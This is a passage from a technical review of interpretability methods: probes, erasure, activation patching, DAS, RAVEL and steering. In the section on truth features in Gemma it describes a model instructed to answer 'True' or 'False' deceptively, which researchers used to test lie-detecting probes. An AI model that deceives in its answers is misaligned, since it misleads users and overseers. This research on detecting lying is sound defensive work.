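In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues against the common shortcut of removing only the probe's direction and treating the change in accuracy as a test of whether the network uses what the probe reads. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as parity, where the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In one network, a new probe fitted after the direction was removed had an accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal.

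When Jiang removed one direction, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, both on parity and on a second task that involved combining permutations. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. The networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, although a new probe still did somewhat better than chance in most of them. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy above chance by at most 4%. The networks have to output parity, so the small effects of removing one direction were clearly misleading.

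In one training run, the network still solved the parity task after INLP had removed 23 directions, even though a new linear probe scored only 51%, near chance. Only the output stage followed the edited layer, so parity must have survived in that layer in some form that the probe could not detect. Refitting a linear probe is therefore a necessary check, but it can't prove that the information is gone.

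Later layers can also restore what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that removing one attention layer of a language model causes another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. Erasing a variable at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it in linear form, but makes the total edit much larger.

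### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a task whose correct algorithm is known: predicting the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket has to match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, so the model needs to find that bracket and determine its type.

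The probes predicted depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. In the main model, their predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. The R² for distance was −0.17, so distance barely counts as decodable. The evidence that depth is decodable is better, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89 in four models trained on harder versions of the task.

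Removing the depth direction from the harder models did not reduce accuracy, and removing a two-dimensional distance subspace from the main model also had no effect. Sharma and colleagues then blocked a single attention edge, the connection through which a closing position receives information from the matching open bracket. In the harder models, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random edge.

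Surprisingly, removing random directions as a control lowered accuracy more than removing distance subspaces of the same size. The drop was 0.20 versus 0.00 for two directions, and 0.49 versus 0.02 for eight. The output evidently depends less on the distance directions than on typical directions in the layer. The null result is therefore unlikely to come from too weak an edit, but this does not rule out a second copy of the variable. Sharma and colleagues do not report fitting a new probe after the removal.

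The location of the edit also matters. The probes read the output of the last block, but the model finds the matching bracket before that point, when attention compares a "query" vector from the closing position with "key" vectors from earlier positions. Editing the last block's output is therefore too late to affect how the model finds the bracket.

When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the attention paid to the matching bracket fell from nearly 1 by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses the geometry that the probes read. They compare this result with edits to the layer's output, but not with random directions in the queries and keys. That control would be important because random directions did so much damage elsewhere in this model.

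Blocking the edge also differs from erasing a variable, because it cuts off everything the matching bracket would supply, including the type the model has to predict. The experiment shows convincingly that the model retrieves the matching bracket through this edge, but it doesn't show whether depth or distance helps the model find that bracket.

### Truth features in Gemma

Whether a network uses what a truth probe reads matters in practice, since a developer might want to detect or prevent lying. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth probe to Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Bürger and colleagues had designed the probe to work with negated statements.

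A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the dot product between each feature's direction and the probe's weights. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

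They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The range in the first row covers sets of 16 to 54 features. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken it. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only ones and 1.0% for random ones.

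Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, so we would expect those features to change more answers. More interestingly, the probe-only features had little effect on the answers, even though they changed the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did. This fits the difference between decoder and encoding directions, since a probe may give a feature a large weight just to cancel interference.

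Features chosen by both probe weight and activity changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by weight alone. Probe weights are therefore more informative when combined with the activations, as in the correction that Haufe and colleagues proposed.

It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features supply evidence for truth, so removing them makes "False" more likely. But removing features that only raised the probability of the word "True" would have the same effect.

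### Concepts that a probe can read but an edit cannot change

Adding a variable's direction is a different kind of test from removing it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent the category something belongs to, such as "part of Japan" for Tokyo. They tested five areas: locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms.

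Their accuracy score is the share of items whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct category's direction. For their causality score, they subtract the correct category's direction at every layer and add another's, for example replacing Japan with France. The edit succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the new category than to the old one.

In Qwen3 14B, accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across the five areas, but causality was lower, from 0.12 to 0.55. The gap was widest for organisms, where accuracy was 0.80 and causality 0.12. Llama 3.2 3B did much better on the same examples, with a causality of at least 0.63 in every area except research topics. Directions learned in one area often remained accurate in another, but edits along them were much less likely to work there.

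The low scores show that editing along these particular directions at the chosen strength failed. Information about category membership must still reach Qwen's output somehow, because Sakata and colleagues kept only examples for which the models could already name the right category.

A high score is easier to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same length. This shows that the directions can influence the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them.

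### Activations that no input would produce

An edit can also change the output because it creates an activation unlike any the later layers received in training. Suppose one coordinate is 9 for singular nouns and 11 for plural ones. Setting it to 0 removes the distinction but also moves it far outside its normal range. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the distinction with a much smaller change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares edits by how far they push an activation relative to its normal range, and questions whether some apparent self-repair is really repair.

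Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed checking the edit itself before interpreting its effect. They train separate "validation probes" on data where the variables are independent, then score each edit on two criteria. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target variable, and selectivity measures how little it changes the others. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's comparison with random labels.)

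When the aim is to remove a variable, a complete edit should leave the validation probe undecided. For a variable with k values, the completeness of a removal is

1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities for all values. If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 75%, for example, δ is 0.25 and completeness is 0.5.

Canby and colleagues tested how BERT chooses between singular and plural verbs. The target variable was the number of the subject, and the other was the number of a distracting noun, as in "the boy with the keys". At the last layer, with each method at its best setting, the scores were:

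| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, which removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep, which switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three nonlinear switching methods | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each activation to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries. With most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, which is strong evidence that the direction can control the verb. But in layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods balanced completeness and selectivity better, so AlterRep's advantage may be limited to the last few layers.

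Canby and colleagues suggest that removing grammatical number from an activation scores badly because no real sentence has a noun without a number. Replacing "boy" with "boys", by contrast, produces an ordinary sentence.

The completeness score may also underrate removal because it penalizes confident predictions even when they carry no information. If a validation probe predicted "singular" with certainty for every erased activation, its predictions would reveal nothing about the original grammatical number, yet completeness would be 0. Fitting a new probe to the erased activations, as Jiang recommends, would distinguish this case from a failed erasure.

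One way to keep the edit realistic is to patch in an activation copied from another real input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, whereas erasure tests what happens without it. The two tests can give different results. In one of Jiang's pretrained networks, patching a late layer restored 97.5% of the difference between the correct and corrupted outputs on the parity task, but removing any single probe direction had almost no effect.

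### Use without disentanglement, and disentanglement without use

Suppose a network has to output z₁ and its last layer holds JOINT. If we write the activation as ½(1, z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), output weights of (0, 2, 0, 0) recover z₁ exactly, and erasing z₁ with LEACE reduces the output to chance. The network therefore uses z₁, although the direction that encodes z₁ turns by 90 degrees whenever z₂ changes. Now suppose another network's last layer holds SEPARATE, but its output depends only on the second coordinate. Erasing z₁ has no effect there, even though the two variables are perfectly separated. If we swapped the two codes and adjusted the output weights, we would get the same two erasure results, so these results give no evidence about disentanglement.

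Entanglement makes it harder to interpret a test of whether the network uses a variable. In SEPARATE, all four erasure methods remove z₁ and leave z₂ alone, so any change in the output must come from removing z₁. In SLANTED, the methods don't all remove the same thing. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that many properties of language may be intertwined in BERT, in which case it may be impossible to erase one and keep the rest intact.

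Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found a variable that avoids most of these difficulties. English uses "a" before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds, whatever the spelling. Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of words such as "banana" and "apple", whose spelling matches their sound, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly across three language models.

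With the classifier's direction removed, new linear classifiers did no better than chance in cross-validation, and a nonlinear one stayed close to chance. The embeddings therefore seem to encode the variable along only one direction.

Kim and Lee tested whether the models use this direction by inventing word embeddings that resembled real ones and varying only the component along it. All three models switched from "a" to "an" as this component moved from a value typical of words that begin with a consonant to one typical of words that begin with a vowel. The models could not have memorized an article for the invented words, which had never appeared in training.

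The effect did not carry over to direct questions about how a word sounds, so a network may use a variable for one task but not for another. The test with invented words measured only the choice of article. Moving the activations along the direction might also have changed other things the models infer about the word.

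## Testing whether one variable can be changed without the others

Kim and Lee's edit switched "a" to "an". An edit like this shows selective control, the strictest meaning of "disentangled", only if it changes nothing else about the sentence.

### Pushing an activation along a probe

One might try to change z₁ by moving the activation along its probe's weights w. Adding w/|w|² raises the probe's output by exactly 1. In SEPARATE, this doesn't affect the readout of z₂. In SLANTED, the step is (0.25, −0.43), which lowers the readout of z₂ by 0.87. Going from z₁ = −1 to z₁ = +1 takes two such steps, which would lower a z₂ readout of +1 to −0.73. As before, adding the encoding direction a₁ instead leaves the readout of z₂ unchanged.

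JOINT fails in a different way. With z₂ = +1, moving z₁ from −1 to +1 along its probe changes the activation from (0, 0, 1, 0) to

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

which matches none of the four valid activations. Linear probes do not detect the problem, since both z₁ and z₂ read +1. But in the coordinates ½(1, z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), the new activation is ½(1, 1, 1, −1), so the product term still has its old value. If a later layer uses that term to compute whether z₁ and z₂ are equal, it will get the wrong answer. The correct edit would depend on z₂, the variable that it is supposed to leave alone.

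### Swapping part of an activation between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, a researcher replaces part of an activation with the same part from another input, rather than choosing the change by hand. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with cities. A language model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces part of its activation with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model now answers "Asia", that is evidence that this part encodes the continent. If the same replacement also leaves "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak", the part encodes continent separately from language.

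The replaced part is usually a subspace. If the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the new activation is

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_b comes from the base input (Paris) and h_s from the source input (Tokyo).

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the subspace from the model's outputs:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, with the target variable as one of its steps.
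2. For many pairs of inputs, work out what the algorithm would output for the base input if the target variable had its value from the source input.
3. Swap the current subspace between the two activations and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely. The network itself stays frozen.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the network gives the predicted output. DAS and probes both require labels, but researchers fit probes to the activations and fit DAS to the effect of an edit.

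In SEPARATE, swapping along (1, 0) works for every pair. SLANTED is harder. Take a base with z₁ = −1 and z₂ = +1, and a source with the opposite values. The result should be +1 for both variables, but the exact decoders read:

| Direction swapped in SLANTED | z₁ after the swap | z₂ after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights for z₁ | +1 | −0.73 |
| Encoding direction a₁ | −0.73 | +1 |

No other single direction in the plane gives both variables the right sign for every pair. The swap that works measures the difference with the decoder and adds it along the encoding direction:

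h′ = h_b + a₁w₁ᵀ(h_s − h_b)

This is not an orthogonal projection, so standard DAS, which only rotates the activation space, can't find it. A low DAS score therefore doesn't prove that selective control is impossible. In JOINT, even these more general swaps can't produce the correct activation for every pair.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

Huang and colleagues turned the Paris example into a benchmark, RAVEL, with five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. The benchmark tests methods on entities or sentence templates absent from their training data, generally using only facts that the model gets right.

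Each method proposes a part of the activation for each attribute and receives two scores. "Cause" is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. "Iso", for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave the answers about other attributes unchanged. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

An average of 0.5 does not show that a method has isolated a variable. Swapping the entire activation between two cities that have nothing in common would ideally give a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of 0, while leaving the activation unchanged gives a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1.

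A perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe requires the activation to represent a combination that no real city has. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no feature that changes one attribute and preserves the others, and they consider such failures informative about how the model organizes its knowledge.

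In RAVEL's original tests on Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of DAS trained to change the target attribute while preserving the others. It beat principal components, sparse autoencoders and swapping the subspace that a linear probe reads. *MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark that includes RAVEL's questions about countries, continents and languages, also found that these attributes could generally be separated, although the evidence was weaker for Llama-3. Swapping the whole activation did not separate them at all.

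In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained subspaces to reproduce the model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers, so their method doesn't need correct labels. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS for every model and attribute tested, but better than the other published methods in all but one case. They attribute the gap with DAS to the models spreading their probability over many possible answers.

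These results are good evidence that language models have subspaces that allow fairly selective control of facts about cities. They don't suggest that an ordinary probe would find those subspaces, since the best method trains directly on the outputs used to score the benchmark.

RAVEL requires a model that answers questions in text. For other models, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose similar measures based on probes in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They test whether a probe can predict a second concept from the first concept's subspace, and whether a probe can still predict the second concept after they remove that subspace from the activations.

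In BERT's activations for short biographies, two different subspaces each retained all the decodable information about gender. One came from the weights of a classifier and the other from LEACE. Removing the classifier's subspace left much of the gender information behind, while removing the LEACE subspace left almost none. A researcher who measured angles using only one of these subspaces could reach a conclusion that does not hold for the other. Since all these measures rely on probes, they can't show what happens to the model's output.

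### Swaps that work through an idle pathway

Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), objected that a swap can succeed through a pathway that the network normally leaves idle. Their simplest example is a network with one input, x, and three neurons:

- Neuron 1 equals x, but has no connection to the output.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, but has a connection to the output with a weight of 2.
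- Neuron 3 equals x and has a connection to the output with a weight of 1.

The output is x, and all of it comes from neuron 3. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, with x = 3 in the base and x = 5 in the source. The swap splits the difference of 2 equally between the two neurons, so neuron 1 rises from 3 to 4 and neuron 2 from 0 to 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as for the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is perfect, although the network does not normally use this direction to compute its output.

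Erasing the direction is just as misleading. It sets neuron 2 to −x/2, which makes the output 0, so the network appears to depend on the direction. But the output remains x when neurons 1 and 2 are removed together, which shows that the network doesn't need them to produce it.

Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into the part that later layers can read and the part they can't, then swapping only along the readable part. In the example, the readable part is neuron 2, which is 0 for every input, so the swap has no effect. A swap that keeps most of its effect under this test is evidence against the illusion.

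Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine code can also have a component that has no effect on later layers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and extends this exchange. SLANTED supports Wu and colleagues' reply. If a later layer reads only z₂, with weights (0, 2), the first coordinate has no effect on it, even though three quarters of the squared length of a₂ lies along that coordinate. Having such a component is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction. The three-neuron network still shows that a successful swap can be misleading, because its swap works only by activating a neuron that no input activates.

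Sutter and colleagues show that the problem can arise without an idle neuron. Suppose one direction separates two groups of inputs and an unrelated direction changes the output. They prove that if both directions do so by a wide enough margin, an invertible linear map can link them. Swapping one coordinate of the mapped activation then seems to show that the network computes the output from the group. They call the result a parasite feature. A similar theorem with stricter assumptions covers rotations, the maps that standard DAS uses.

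To find one in a real model, they invented a rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1B does not follow this rule. But after they added a small linear map to the rotation, they could change the number of the verb by swapping the "gender" of the subject.

Their other example is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a "carry" from the units digits. If so, replacing that carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Muratore and Mathis quote benchmark figures in which DAS with rotations alone reaches 65% accuracy on such swaps at the best layer. Sutter and colleagues obtained high accuracy with the extra linear map.

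They then moved activations to every part of the two-dimensional plane that the method had found. Inputs with and without a carry lay on different sides of the plane, but the answer changed only when activations moved perpendicular to the direction separating those inputs. For subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as one would expect if the model used the feature. Removing the plane for the carry lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Later layers might have compensated for the removal, but together the two tests are convincing evidence that the model does not normally compute the carry in this plane.

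One response would be to allow only rotations, but the selective swap in SLANTED needs a more general linear map. A better safeguard is to check where the activations of ordinary inputs lie, as Sutter and colleagues did. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care that the swap uses an unusual pathway, but a researcher who claims to have found the network's own code for a variable should care.

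### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

Copying only a learned subspace can also change the output more than copying the entire activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that the median DAS score on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, is two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. One could take this as a sign that DAS isolates the variable more cleanly.

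Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the other parts must be in the opposite direction.

SLANTED has this property when the output is the readout of z₂. Suppose the base and source inputs differ only in z₂, which is −1 in the base and +1 in the source. Copying the whole activation from source to base raises the output by 2. Swapping only the component along a direction 60 degrees from a₁ raises it by 3, and swapping only the component perpendicular to that direction lowers it by 1. The 60-degree direction has the largest effect of any direction, and it lies halfway between the encoding direction of z₂, at 30 degrees, and the decoder, at 90 degrees.

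DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more likely, so it favours directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the output in fourteen models. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that a variable is disentangled. Studies that use DAS should also report the effects of copying the whole activation and of copying random subspaces. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) similarly counts only a learned subspace's margin over simpler baselines.

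### Steering four concepts in two language models

Most studies of steering test whether an edit changes its target, without measuring what else changes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested both with four concepts in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, each with known labels:

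- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations, then scored the results before doing any steering.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether single features track single concepts. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated most strongly with that value in the training sentences. They then computed the same correlation on the test sentences and averaged the results. For a probe, the "feature" is the probe's output.

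DCI-ES is a family of scores that begins by training classifiers to predict each concept from all the features and recording how important each feature is. If pᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's importance that belongs to concept j, the disentanglement of feature i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. The score is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. With two concepts and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to the features that help to predict one concept, so it is high when a single feature is enough. Informativeness is the accuracy of the classifiers, and explicitness is high when simple classifiers suffice. (The S stands for size, which the study did not use.)

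Each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept value and at chance on the other concepts. Mueller and colleagues then made positive sentiment and the science domain increasingly correlated in the training data, while keeping the concepts independent in the test data. The probes' MCC stayed steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 0.9. Up to 0.9, it remained higher than the autoencoders' MCC. The pattern was similar when they correlated the past tense with the passive voice. One type of autoencoder, trained on differences between pairs of activations, kept a steady MCC throughout.

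The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept well usually took about ten of them. From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might fail to change its target concept but would rarely change anything else.

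To test this, they set the feature with the highest correlation to five times its maximum activation and measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They summarized the changes with two ratios. Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on this concept. Both use absolute values, and both can exceed 1. With a correlation of 0.1 in the training data, the averages were:

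| Autoencoder | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to 3.4 times the intended one. The other three concepts have seven to nine values in total, so each value moves about 40% to 50% as much as the target on average. This is better than moving everything equally, which would score between 0.11 and 0.14, but it is far from selective. These scores are averages, and individual concepts vary widely. In Gemma, for instance, the highest independence for any one concept was 1.67.

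Mueller and colleagues next steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so interactions between features can't explain the poor selectivity.

SLANTED shows that effects can add exactly even when each move changes both variables. Moving one unit along the probe for z₁ raises z₁ by 1 and lowers z₂ by 0.87, and moving one unit along the probe for z₂ raises z₂ by 1 and lowers z₁ by 0.87. Making both moves raises each variable by 0.13, the sum of the separate effects.

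The study's main weakness is that it measured these effects with another linear probe instead of in the text the models wrote. This probe used final-layer activations to estimate how strongly each concept was present. Mueller and colleagues checked that it could distinguish the concepts in ordinary sentences, but steering to five times the normal maximum produces activations unlike any in the probe's training data. Some of the apparent side effects may therefore be probe errors.

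The additivity is also less surprising because the probe's scores are a linear function of the final activation. The autoencoders trained on differences operate on the final layer, so adding two of their changes must add the effects on the probe's scores. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, whose edits pass through several more layers before reaching the probe.

A few samples of generated text suggest that steering did affect the output. Turning up a science feature changed the subject of Gemma's continuation of "Once upon a time" from a box of pencils to a girl with a rare genetic disorder. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the final probe, instead of by correlation, made steering stronger but slightly less selective. The overall finding is therefore plausible, although checking the model's answers, as RAVEL does, would make it more secure. The steering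 also used autoencoder features, so it doesn't directly test steering along a probe's weights.

### Scores that depend on the choice of coordinates

Selective steering can fail despite high disentanglement scores, and it may still be possible when the scores are low. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested MCC, DCI disentanglement and R² on artificial codes with known structure. One code was a dense, invertible linear mixture, in which every coordinate contains some of every variable. A linear probe can still recover all the variables from this code, but the DCI disentanglement score fell to nearly zero.

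Rotating SEPARATE by 45 degrees gives such a mixture, with coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each coordinate is equally important for both variables, so the disentanglement score is 0. The encoding directions are still at right angles, however, and one can still change either variable without affecting the other:

| Code | MCC | Change in z₂ when z₁ rises by 1 along its probe |
|---|---|---|
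| SEPARATE | 1 | 0 |
| SEPARATE, rotated | 0.71 | 0 |
| SLANTED | 0.88 | −0.87 |
| JOINT | 0.58 | 0, but the activation is not valid |

SLANTED is much worse than the rotated code for steering along a probe, but it has a higher MCC because its second coordinate happens to contain only z₂. MCC and disentanglement are suitable measures of whether each variable has its own coordinate, which is not the case in the rotated code.

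MCC can also be too high. If the two coordinates are z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂, the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive gives an MCC of 0.89 when the variables are independent but 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the code is the same. Having few examples also inflates MCC. Pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when the number of variables and the number of coordinates were each half the number of examples. Mueller and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing features on the training sentences and scoring them on separate sentences in which the concepts were independent.

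The sparse autoencoders' high disentanglement scores are less reliable because they may partly reflect the autoencoders' size. Joshi and colleagues found that, for dense mixtures, this score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of variables, and the autoencoders have far more features than the four concepts in the study. But the models' original activations also have far more coordinates than concepts and scored lower, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
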